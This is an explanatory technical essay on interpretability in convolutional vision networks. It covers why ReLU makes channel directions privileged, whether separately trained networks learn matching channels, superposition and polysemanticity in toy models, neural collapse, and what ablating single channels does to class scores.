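The rotation experiments show that AlexNet's channels are special but not what makes them so. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, suggest that the cause is the nonlinearity. They ask which changes to a layer we can make before the ReLU and still correct after it. More precisely, they look for invertible matrices $A$ that have a matching invertible matrix $B$ such that, for every $x$,

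$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

If there were no nonlinearity, every invertible $A$ would qualify, with $B=A$. With a ReLU, the only matrices that qualify are those that reorder the channels, multiply each by a positive number, or do both. For example, swapping two channels and doubling one of them gives the same result whether it is done before or after the ReLU.

Rotating a layer's values by 45 degrees before the ReLU can change the output. In a layer with two channels, the ReLU turns the point $(0,-1)$ into $(0,0)$. If we rotate the point first, it becomes about $(0.71,-0.71)$, and the ReLU turns that into $(0.71,0)$. To undo this change, a later linear map would have to send $(0.71,0)$ to $(0,0)$.

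The ReLU should turn the point $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. The rotation moves this point to about $(1.41,0)$, and the ReLU leaves it there. Since $(1.41,0)$ is twice $(0.71,0)$, any linear map that sends $(0.71,0)$ to zero also sends $(1.41,0)$ to zero, so no linear map can get both points right. Adding a constant doesn't help, because the rotation and the ReLU both leave $(0,0)$ in place and it has to end up there, so the constant would have to be zero.

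Godfrey and colleagues prove that the transformations a ReLU allows are exactly those that permute the positive channel axes. They also prove that any finite set of directions that all these transformations preserve must lie along the channel axes. So the ReLU makes the channel directions mathematically special even before training.

They checked that this matters in practice using a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with about 87% accuracy. They transformed one layer before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. Random reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy much less than random rotation did.

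In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) did a harsher version of this experiment on a similar network with 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer before its ReLU, froze it, and retrained everything after it. Then they did the same to each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random weights.

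These results are consistent with the AlexNet retraining experiment, in which rotation barely reduced performance. Zhou and colleagues rotated the activity after the ReLU, so the next layer's weights could compensate for the rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated it before the ReLU, which then set the wrong parts of the signal to zero.

### The readout can absorb a rotation

As in the rotated AlexNet layer, the readout in ResNet-50 can undo a rotation of the final layer's channels without changing the class scores, because rotating the channels only rotates their averages. A rotation also preserves lengths, so the new readout weights have the same total squared size as the old ones. A penalty on that size, which is common in training, therefore doesn't favor the channels over other directions. If the channels match concepts better than other directions do, the cause must be the ReLU before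 the averaging or how training works.

A ReLU can make channel directions special because it applies a cut-off to each channel separately. Suppose a network should count positive evidence for a wheel and ignore negative evidence. If one channel carries only the wheel signal, the ReLU does this. If the channel carries the sum of a wheel signal and a fur signal, the ReLU applies its cut-off to the sum, so strong evidence against fur can erase moderate evidence for a wheel. Keeping some signals in separate channels can therefore help the network, though these are not necessarily the signals that people have words for.

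Godfrey and colleagues show that when skip connections join the outputs of several blocks, we can reorder or rescale one block's channels only if we do the same to the channels of the others. In ResNet-50's last stage, the skip connections in the second and third blocks copy each block's input across unchanged. Channel 140 of the final layer is therefore tied to channel 140 of the two blocks before it. A ReLU also acts on that channel after every block.

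The symmetry argument shows that the network's arithmetic treats channels differently from other directions, but it doesn't show that channels correspond to anything a person would recognise. Godfrey and colleagues say only that the argument may justify the usual focus on single channels, and they returned to Network Dissection to find out whether it does.

### Rotating ResNet-50 with and without its last ReLU

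They compared three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50. The second was a ResNet-50 that kept the ReLUs inside its blocks but not the one that normally follows the addition at the end of each block. The third was a ConvNeXt of similar size, a newer convolutional design that also has no nonlinearity after the addition. In each network, they rotated the output of a residual block by increasing amounts and counted how many of the resulting directions qualified as concept detectors.

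| Network | ReLU on the block's output | Detectors as the rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Yes | Fewer |
| Modified ResNet-50 | No | About the same number |
| ConvNeXt | No | More |

The two networks without the ReLU also had far fewer channels that matched a concept. This is the most direct evidence that ResNet-50's channels are special and that the ReLU helps make them so. The modified ResNet-50 still reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as an ordinary one, so a network can classify accurately without such channels.

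Godfrey and colleagues don't specify in their written description which block they rotated, so the result may not apply to the final layer. The two ResNet-50s also differ in their training as well as in the ReLU. They used published weights for the ordinary one but trained the modified one themselves with their own settings, which could also have affected the number of detectors. Training several matched pairs would separate the effect of the ReLU from that of the training settings.

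The flat result for the modified network could also be partly a floor effect, since a rotation can't remove many matches if few channels match a concept to begin with. But a floor effect can't explain why ConvNeXt gained detectors, which happened because its channels matched concepts less often than random directions did.

The symmetry argument doesn't predict this result. If a layer's channels were arbitrary, rotating them should make them neither better nor worse as detectors. ConvNeXt's channels seem to be special in some other way that makes them worse detectors. One possible cause is that each ConvNeXt block begins with a convolution that filters every channel separately. A rotation would disturb this step even though no ReLU comes before it. In the modified ResNet-50, by contrast, each block begins with a 1×1 convolution that combines all the channels, so its weights could be adjusted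 to cancel a rotation.

Godfrey and colleagues saw a similar rise with rotation in a convolutional layer inside a residual block of the modified ResNet-50. So an advantage for channels at the end of a block may not extend to the filters inside it.

### Can training favour channels without a ReLU?

Two studies from 2025 tested the role of the nonlinearity in other ways and seem to reach opposite conclusions.

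Activation functions normally act along the axes of the individual units, so we can't tell whether activity lines up with the units or with the activation function. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, designed activation functions that act along other directions. In one example, a layer with 24 units applied tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, along 48 directions that were not the unit axes.

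To see where the activity went, he took two of these special directions, which define a plane, and turned a pointer through a full circle in it. Let $b(\theta)$ be the pointer at angle $\theta$ and $\hat a(x)$ the layer's activity for input $x$, scaled to length 1. At every angle he measured the share of inputs whose activity lay close to the pointer:

$$\text{share}(\theta)=\frac{\text{number of inputs with } \hat a(x)\cdot b(\theta)\ge 0.9}{\text{number of inputs}}.$$

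A value of at least 0.9 means an angle of at most about 26 degrees. If activity clusters around the special directions, the share rises each time the pointer passes one and falls in between. If activity is spread evenly across directions, the share stays level.

Before training, the share was very low at every angle. After training, it rose near the special directions and fell away from them. It varied by around 90% of the dataset in some planes but hardly at all in many others, so the activity gathered around only some of the available directions. It did not gather around the unit axes when the activation function favoured a different set of directions.

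Bird removed other possible causes of alignment as far as he could. He placed no activation function directly before the layer he measured, so the function could not have aligned the activity simply by compressing it. He also used no normalisation and chose a training method that doesn't favour any direction. This is good evidence that an activation function can cause alignment. But his networks were small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR images. Activity that gathers around a direction also need not stand for a single concept. Bird found some units that responded to particular groups of images, but he describes the general alignment as suggestive of such units, not proof of them.

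Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, looked at much larger networks, including ResNet-50, AlexNet, ConvNeXt and several vision transformers. They did not match units to labelled concepts. Instead, they asked how few units they needed to predict one person's brain activity, recorded in a scanner while the person looked at photographs. The procedure has four steps:

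1. Fit a linear model that predicts the brain recordings from all the units in a layer.
2. Rank the units by the size of their weights in this model.
3. Fit the model again with only the highest-ranked units, and measure how well it predicts recordings that it has not seen.
4. Repeat this after a random rotation of the layer, and again after a rotation to its principal components, the directions that account for as much of the variation in activity as possible.

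With all the units included, the three versions predict equally well, because a rotation loses no information. With only a few, the original units should do better than random directions if the useful information is concentrated in them. Robinson and Bonner's score divides this advantage by that of the principal components. Suppose the top few directions predict the recordings with a correlation of 0.20 after a random rotation, 0.26 with the original units and 0.30 with the principal components. The original units then have an advantage of 0.06 and the principal components 0.10, so the score is 0.6.

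Only some networks had specialised units by this measure. Several vision transformers had them in layers whose output doesn't pass through a nonlinearity, and in some cases the original units did as well as the principal components. Robinson and Bonner conclude that specialised units don't require a nonlinearity at the layer's output. Transformers of the same design had more specialised units after CLIP training or self-supervised training, which uses no labels, than after training on ImageNet classes.

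The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bird removed the other causes he could and showed that an activation function is enough to produce alignment. Robinson and Bonner showed that alignment can occur without an activation function at the layer's output, but other causes may have contributed in their networks. Their measure is also different, since a unit that helps predict brain activity may not match any concept a person could name.

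One of those other causes may be the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training. Robinson and Bonner describe this as a leading explanation for similar effects in transformers. Adam, a common optimiser, scales each weight's updates according to that weight's own history. If we rotated the layer, Adam would keep separate histories for different combinations of weights, and training would take a different course. Ordinary gradient descent with momentum doesn't favour any particular directions, because rotating the weights rotates all its updates in the same way.

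For a standard ResNet-50, the optimiser is an unlikely cause, because He and colleagues trained theirs using ordinary gradient descent with momentum. Godfrey and colleagues used the same kind of optimiser for a version without the ReLU and found no advantage for its channels. ConvNeXt was trained with a version of Adam, and its channels did worse than random directions. So even if Adam favours the channels, this doesn't always make them better concept detectors.

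Batch normalisation could also matter. It reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training. But batch normalisation alone doesn't seem to make channels special, because the modified ResNet-50 kept it and its channels still did no better than random directions. The ReLU is therefore the best-supported explanation for ResNet-50, though the evidence comes mostly from one modified network.

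### Do separately trained networks learn the same channels?

If the task and the ReLU together determine what each channel stands for, two networks trained from different random weights should end up with the same final-layer channels in a different order. If the channels are partly arbitrary, the two final layers may hold the same information but divide it among their channels differently.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li and colleagues tried to match the units of two such networks one to one. They found groups of units in one network that were quite similar to groups in the other. Zhou and colleagues cite this work as evidence that many units converge, while Godfrey and colleagues cite it as evidence that two networks are not simply reordered copies of each other. Both can be true if some units have a close match and others have none.

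Godfrey and colleagues measured the mismatch by stitching networks together. They connected the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another with a small adapter, trained only that adapter, and compared the stitched network's accuracy with the average accuracy of the two originals. In one version, the adapter could apply any linear map to the channels. In the other, it could only reorder and rescale them, so it would succeed only if the networks matched channel by channel.

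They did this with 32 pairs of five-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 to about 91% accuracy. The unrestricted adapter nearly preserved the original accuracy. The restricted adapter lost more, but less than about 10 percentage points at all but one layer. So channel-by-channel matching accounts for much of the relation between the two networks, and the rest requires mixing channels.

The restricted adapter also did well for its size. With $n$ channels, it has $n$ adjustable scales plus a choice of order. Godfrey and colleagues compared it with the simplest mixing adapter, which reduces all the channels to a single number and then expands that number again. The mixing adapter has $2n-1$ adjustable values but did worse in these networks.

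Stitching lowered accuracy considerably more in ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 than in the five-layer networks, especially in later layers. Reordering and rescaling worked better between residual blocks than inside them, where it did worse than every other kind of adapter tested. In a wider ResNet-18, also trained on CIFAR-10, stitching generally lowered accuracy less. Neither network is close to ResNet-50 in both size and training data, so the gap at ResNet-50's final layer could be larger or smaller.

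*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared convolutional networks that differed in their starting weights, design (ResNet-20 or VGG-16) or training data (CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100). The networks' channel axes were more closely aligned than expected by chance, though far from identical.

Brown and colleagues are more sceptical. They took pairs of ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 and reordered the channels of one to match the other's as closely as possible. The correlation between matched channels was well below 1 and hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Surprisingly, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones did, except when the networks were at their narrowest.

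This finding is compatible with an above-chance match because the two studies make different comparisons. One tests whether channels match better than arbitrary axes would, and the other tests whether training makes them more alike than they were at the start. Untrained channels may match well because they compute simple things, such as overall brightness or colour, that are bound to recur in any large set of random filters. Training could then make channels more specialised and less alike while they still match better than arbitrary axes.

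Networks that share their first few blocks can also agree far more than these averages imply. Brown and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10, copied its first few blocks into a second network, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to make the later channels match much more closely. The same happened with vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Brown and colleagues suggest that skip connections carry the early choice of axes through the network. If so, what a particular channel stands for may depend partly on accidents early in training, even if the ReLU ensures that channels in general are special.

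*Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes conditions under which such accidents should not matter. It calls two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant can turn one into the other, and strongly aligned if each channel in one is a rescaled channel in the other. Its main result is that, for a sufficiently hard task, two networks that are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers are also strongly aligned. The 45-degree example makes this plausible, because two networks that differed by a rotation before a ReLU could not also differ by only a linear map after it.

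The networks in the stitching experiments evidently don't fully meet these conditions. Their layers may be only approximately related by a linear map, or CIFAR-10 may be too easy to force a unique solution. ImageNet is harder, so ResNet-50s trained on it might agree more closely. But any such agreement in the final layer would have to come from its own ReLU and the layers before it, since the linear readout after it works equally well with any rotation.

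The channels of two networks can also match human concepts without matching each other. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet on scenes three more times from different starting weights, and the number of concepts with a detector was similar each time. Two networks might each have a hundred clean detectors but share only half of them, or one might have a single channel for a concept while the other has three. A poor match between networks is therefore weaker evidence against concept channels than a failed rotation test.

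## Why a network might mix concepts in one channel or spread them over many

A ReLU gives a network some reason to keep signals in separate channels, yet Mu and Andreas judged 31% of the final-layer channels they sampled to be polysemantic. The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Polysemanticity describes how a channel responds, and superposition is only one possible cause of it, though people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. The observation is older than the hypothesis. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it in machine learning to a 2016 paper on "multifaceted" neurons, and neuroscientists call the same thing mixed selectivity.

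### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks so small that they could see what happened to every feature. The input is a list of $n$ invented features, $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Each is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover it:

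$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training adjusts $W$ and the biases $b$ to reduce the loss

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2,$$

where $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ matters.

Without the ReLU, the best such network stores the $m$ most important features at right angles and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity, which is how often each feature is absent. When Elhage and colleagues compressed five features into two dimensions, the network stored only two of them if all five were usually present. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

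Storing an extra feature reduces the error when that feature is present, but its overlap with other features causes interference when they are present too. If features are rare, they seldom appear together, so the interference adds little error on average. Shi and colleagues work this out for a single dimension and two features, each independently on with probability $p$ and otherwise off. If the network stores only one feature, it misses the other with probability $p$. If it stores both in opposite directions, they cancel when both are present, and it gets both wrong. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected number of errors is $2p^2$. For $p=0.05$, sharing the dimension reduces the expected number of errors from 0.05 to 0.005.

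This depends on the ReLU that follows the decoder. Shi and colleagues show that a purely linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained in this example, however rare the features are. A ResNet's readout is linear with no ReLU after it, so any interference passes into the class scores. The interference may still be harmless, because the classification is right as long as the correct class has the highest score.

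### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions at 120 degrees to one another are enough to show how the interference works:

$$w_1=(1,0),\quad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The overlap between any two is their inner product, $\cos 120^\circ=-\tfrac12$. To read feature $i$, the decoder calculates $w_i\cdot h$ and applies the ReLU. With zero bias and every present feature at strength 1, the results are:

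| Features present | $h$ | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the other two readings are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero, so the decoder recovers the feature exactly. With two features present, the decoder identifies both but reads each at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel and the network can't distinguish the input from one with no features. If each feature is present independently in 5% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 0.7%.

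*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to store red, green and blue in two numbers. A dark red (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, ⅔, ⅔) have the same representation. If at most two of the three colours can be present, the ambiguity disappears, but the salmon pink, which contains all three, can no longer occur.

Each of the two coordinates of $h$ is polysemantic. The second coordinate, for example, is 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3. Elhage and colleagues also measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. For unit-length directions this is

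$$D_i=\frac{1}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}=\frac{1}{1+\frac14+\frac14}=\frac23,$$

so the three shares add up to the two available dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which giving one feature more of the limited space leaves less for the others.

### What this predicts for 2,048 channels

A layer with many dimensions has room for many directions that are almost at right angles. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two, ignoring its sign, is at least

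$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}.$$

With 10,000 features in 2,048 dimensions, this lower limit is 0.02, or an angle of about 89 degrees. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove limits on how many features can be present at once if a decoder like the one above is to identify them. For well-spread directions and random combinations of features, the number can be on the order of $d/\log n$, but for a guarantee that covers every combination, it is on the order of $\sqrt d$. Ignoring constant factors, these limits are about 220 and 45 features for this layer.

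These results assume that activity can be negative, as in the toy network's compressed layer, but ResNet-50's final ReLU rules that out. If a feature appearing alone produces activity along its own direction, that direction can't have negative entries. Two features then can't point in opposite directions, and any interference between them is positive. The layer could still hold 10,000 features with little overlap if each used only a few channels. Suppose each feature used 40 channels chosen at random. Two features would share 0.8 of a channel on average, for an average overlap of about 0.02, but each channel would be used by about 195 features, so nearly every channel would be polysemantic.

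The final layer may not need to hold so many features. The readout produces only 1,000 ImageNet class scores, so it can use at most 1,000 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions, and the class directions could all be at right angles to one another. ResNet-18 has only 512 final channels for the same 1,000 classes, so some of its class directions must overlap, by at least 0.03 according to the same formula. Superposition of classes is therefore more likely in the final layer of ResNet-18 than in one with 2,048 channels.

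The prediction for ResNet-50 depends on how many other features, such as parts and textures, its final layer represents. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) counts the features that a toy network stores. These can all be at right angles unless they outnumber the layer's dimensions, in which case some must overlap. But there is no agreed list of features for a real network. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. The definition also doesn't help us count the features of a network that isn't large enough.

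### Evidence from trained vision networks

Researchers can measure superposition exactly in a toy network, because they chose its features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that exact measurement is impossible in a real model, whose true features are unknown. Elhage and colleagues themselves say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

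Superposition would produce both the cat-and-car channel in InceptionV1 and the combinations of channels that detect concepts in AlexNet. These findings make superposition plausible, but neither shows that a layer holds more features than dimensions.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports that, in toy networks, reducing superposition makes a network more robust to adversarial changes, and training for robustness reduces superposition. If ResNet-50 behaved the same way, the channels of its robust version should mix fewer concepts. But in Zimmermann and colleagues' two-choice task with photographs as references, people did about as well on the robust version's channels as on the ordinary version's. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, since people can also do well on mixed channels.

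### Mixing without superposition

**The features may not line up with the channels.** Rotating a layer can make its channels polysemantic without making its features overlap, as the rotated AlexNet layer illustrated. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change, rather than by how channels respond.

A change of basis need not be a rotation, because the new directions can overlap. The earlier wheel, fur and water example used the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Any two of these have a cosine of ½, even though the example had only three concepts and three channels.

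An overlapping code of this kind is a more natural explanation for ResNet-50's final layer than a pure rotation. Rotating two channel axes by 45 degrees gives the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Channel values can't be negative after a ReLU, so a feature could have the second direction only as a change from some background level of activity.

**The mixing may be an accident of training.** *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that units can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. The weights start out random, so two unrelated features may by chance connect most strongly to the same unit, and training can then strengthen both connections. Noise in the units can cause this, as can regularisation, which penalises certain weights or activations during training.

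In one version of the toy network, a penalty on the size of each weight pushes every feature towards a single unit. With $n$ features and $m$ units, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, and each pair starts on the same unit with probability $1/m$. If both features push the unit in the same direction, they interfere and training separates them. If they push it in opposite directions, a ReLU at the output hides the overlap and they can stay together. About half the pairs are of this kind, so we should expect roughly

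$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac1m\cdot\frac12=\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

polysemantic units. For 1,000 features and 2,048 units, that is about 122, although more than half the units could have remained unused.

The number isn't an estimate for ResNet-50, whose final channels can't be negative, so two features can't share one by pushing it in opposite directions. The toy network also never receives two features at once, so sharing a unit doesn't hurt its performance. Still, the example shows that a network can have polysemantic channels without being short of space.

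**Mixing concepts in one channel may be useful.** *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes features that share dimensions only to save space from features that share them because they are related. Its example of related features is the days of the week, which a model may place together to represent their order. In an image classifier, a channel that responds to both snow and dogs could be useful because both are evidence for huskies and dog sleds. It is harder to think of a similar reason for a channel that responds to cat faces and car fronts.

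### How to tell the causes apart

Each explanation predicts something different about the rest of the layer or about other networks trained in the same way:

| Cause of the mixing | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Features don't line up with the channels | A linear change of basis gives every feature its own axis, with no more than 2,048 features in total |
| Superposition | More than 2,048 features can be read separately, and the readings get worse when many are present |
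| Accident of training | The layer has dimensions to spare, and networks with different starting weights mix different concepts |
| Usefulness to the task | The same concepts share a channel in many networks, and separating them lowers accuracy |

Retraining a network from new starting weights would not be enough to distinguish superposition from accidental mixing. Superposition could also mix different concepts each time, since almost any two rare and unrelated features can share space with little interference. Training wider versions would help, because mixing from superposition should largely disappear once there are more dimensions than features. Accidental mixing should decline more gradually, in proportion to $1/m$ in the toy network, and useful combinations could remain at any width.

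In practice, the hardest part is finding the features. Sparse autoencoders estimate a list of them from a layer's activity, but the number they find depends partly on how researchers set them up. Several causes of mixing may also operate in the same layer. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents accidental mixing as a complement to superposition. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the polysemantic channels of a trained vision network.

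### What happens if training continues for long enough

The theories so far apply to almost any layer, but there is also one about the final layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers after they had learned to label nearly all their training images correctly. They found that the activity reaching the readout gradually settles into a simple arrangement, which they call neural collapse.

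For a ResNet, this activity is the list of channel averages, $\bar a$. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean of $\bar a$ over the training images of class $c$, let $\mu_G$ be the mean over all $C$ classes, and let $m_c=\mu_c-\mu_G$ be the centred class mean. Neural collapse has four parts:

1. The variation within each class shrinks towards zero, so all training images of a class end up with nearly the same channel averages.
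2. The centred means approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two.
3. The readout weights for each class become proportional to its centred mean.
4. The network increasingly chooses the class whose mean is closest to the image's channel averages.

With three classes the cosine is −½, so the centred means form the same 120-degree triangle as the three features in the toy network. With 1,000 classes it is about −0.001, so the means are almost at right angles to each other. This arrangement needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, or 999 for ImageNet. ResNet-50's final layer has enough channels, but ResNet-18's has only 512.

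This geometry doesn't determine what any single channel does. Rotating all the class means together preserves their lengths and the angles between them, and Papyan and colleagues' definition explicitly allows such rotations. A layer could therefore collapse perfectly while every class is spread over all of the layer's channels.

### When collapse would give each channel one class

The ReLU restricts the possible rotations, because no channel average can be negative. Suppose that the class means are at right angles to one another before centring. For any two classes $c$ and $c'$,

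$$\mu_c\cdot\mu_{c'}=\sum_{k=1}^{2048}\mu_{c,k}\,\mu_{c',k}=0.$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so the sum can be zero only if every term is zero. For each channel $k$, at least one of the two classes must therefore have a mean of zero. This holds for every pair of classes, so no channel can have a positive mean for more than one class.

If the variation within classes has also disappeared, all training images in a class have the same channel averages. A channel average of zero means all 49 positions are zero, because none can be negative. Each channel would then be active for the images of at most one class and zero at every position for all other images.

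A network can give each class its own channel only if it has at least as many channels as classes. ResNet-50 has enough, but in ResNet-18 some channels would have to be shared by several classes, no matter how long it was trained.

The assumption about right angles does much of the work here, and neural collapse doesn't guarantee it. Papyan and colleagues' second property concerns the means after centring. If the original means have equal lengths and are at right angles, the centred means have the predicted angles, but the reverse isn't true. The wheel, fur and water example shows this if we treat the three concepts as classes. Subtracting the overall mean, (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), from their directions gives

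$$\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,-\tfrac23\right),\quad \left(\tfrac13,-\tfrac23,\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac23,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right).$$

These vectors have equal lengths, and the cosine between any two is −½, as neural collapse requires. None of the original values is negative, yet every channel is active for two of the three classes.

Class means can also share channels and still be nearly at right angles. If two class means each use ten equally active channels and have one in common, the cosine between them is only 0.1.

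Even where the derivation applies, it predicts detectors for whole classes, not for parts. A wheel channel would be active for bicycles, tractors and sports cars, so the means of these classes could not be at right angles. The layer would also lose whatever distinguishes training images of the same class, such as a car's colour. Its channels would match human concepts only because they would correspond to the labels that people supplied.

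### How close ImageNet networks come

Papyan and colleagues found movement towards neural collapse in all seven datasets they tested, including ImageNet. They trained a residual network, ResNet-152, on ImageNet in conditions that favoured collapse. They used only 600 photographs per class, less than half of those available, left out the random changes to images that normally make a training set harder to memorise, and trained for 300 epochs.

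The ResNet-152 had a test accuracy of 65.4% when it first labelled almost all its training images correctly, and 64.5% at the end of training. Continuing towards collapse did not improve its accuracy, though it did for most of the other networks in the study. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76%, but Papyan and colleagues tested ResNet-50 only on two smaller datasets, so their results don't show how far a standard ImageNet version collapses.

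Oikarinen and Weng's measurements suggest that such a ResNet-50 is far from having one class per channel. On average, a channel's top 100 images accounted for only about 2% of its effect on the output. If the channel were active for only one class, the 50 validation images of that class would account for all of it. Part of this gap could arise because neural collapse describes training images, and new photographs vary more. But channel 140 responded to many kinds of birds from different ImageNet classes, which is hard to reconcile with one class per channel.

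Networks trained on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 may be closer to collapse, since they can label nearly all their training images correctly and have far more channels than classes. If a final channel in one of these networks responds to a single class, that could result from long training on ten labels, so it would be poor evidence about the channels of an ImageNet ResNet-50.

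## What happens when channels are removed, reshaped or read sparsely

A channel can respond to every wheel in a dataset without affecting whether the network predicts "tractor", because the network may not use the channel's activity or may duplicate it elsewhere. Researchers have studied the role of channels in predictions, the subject of Freiesleben's second test, by removing channels from trained networks, training networks to have different channels, and refitting the readout so that it can use only a few channels.

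### What removing a channel does to the class scores

Removing a channel, or ablation, usually means setting it to zero. In the final layer of a ResNet, the effect follows directly from the readout's sum. Every class $c$ loses $w_{c,k}\,\bar a_k$ from its score. If class $c$ was ahead of class $d$, then $d$ overtakes it only if

$$(w_{c,k}-w_{d,k})\,\bar a_k > S_c-S_d.$$

Suppose a perfect wheel channel has an average activation of 2 in a photograph of a tractor:

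| Class | Weight on the wheel channel | Score with the channel | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | 0.9 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Harvester | 0.8 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Barn | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Without the channel, the answer is still "tractor". The channel hardly helps separate tractors from harvesters, because both classes gain almost the same amount from it. But it gives both a large advantage over barns. If the barn score had been 4.5, removing the channel would have changed the answer to "barn". If every class had the same weight on the channel, removing it would never change an answer, however well it detected wheels.

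The effect of removing a channel also depends on the value that replaces it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that in a network trained on CIFAR-10, setting channels to their average values did more damage than setting them to zero, even though an average seems more neutral. This is possibly because a ReLU leaves many channels at zero for most images, so the average adds activity where there was none.

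### Class selectivity and damage

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the channels that respond mostly to one class are also the ones a network needs most. They measured this preference with the class selectivity index, $SI$, which Gale and colleagues later applied to the Monarch unit. The index is the difference between a channel's average activation for the class that activates it most and its average for all the others, divided by the sum of the two averages. It ranges from 0, when the averages are equal, to 1, when only one class activates the channel. Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time from three networks and recorded how much the loss on test images rose.

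In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the damage caused by removal was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Results were similar when the selectivity index was replaced with mutual information, which also counts information a channel carries about several classes.

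They also removed growing numbers of channels in random order, and networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. For the ImageNet ResNet, they removed channels only from the last three layers, close to the readout. Among 200 networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also lost less accuracy from these removals than the five that did worst.

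Morcos and colleagues conclude that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units may even harm a network. But they point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, so a channel that responds to wheels might behave differently.

The measured accuracy loss is an average over all classes, which makes a weak relationship less surprising. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with equal numbers of test images, so removing a channel that matters for only one class can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then gets every image of that class wrong. A less selective channel can look far more important if removing it slightly lowers accuracy on hundreds of classes.

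### Large losses for single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the loss of accuracy on each class separately. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, each trained on ImageNet and on Places. One channel in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Places has 365 classes, so these two account for $(23+15)/365\approx0.1$ points, or about half of the overall drop.

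For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, for waterfalls, and came from removing a channel that responds to them. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five channels that mattered most to a class, its accuracy fell by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random channels made almost no difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that some units are important for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none.

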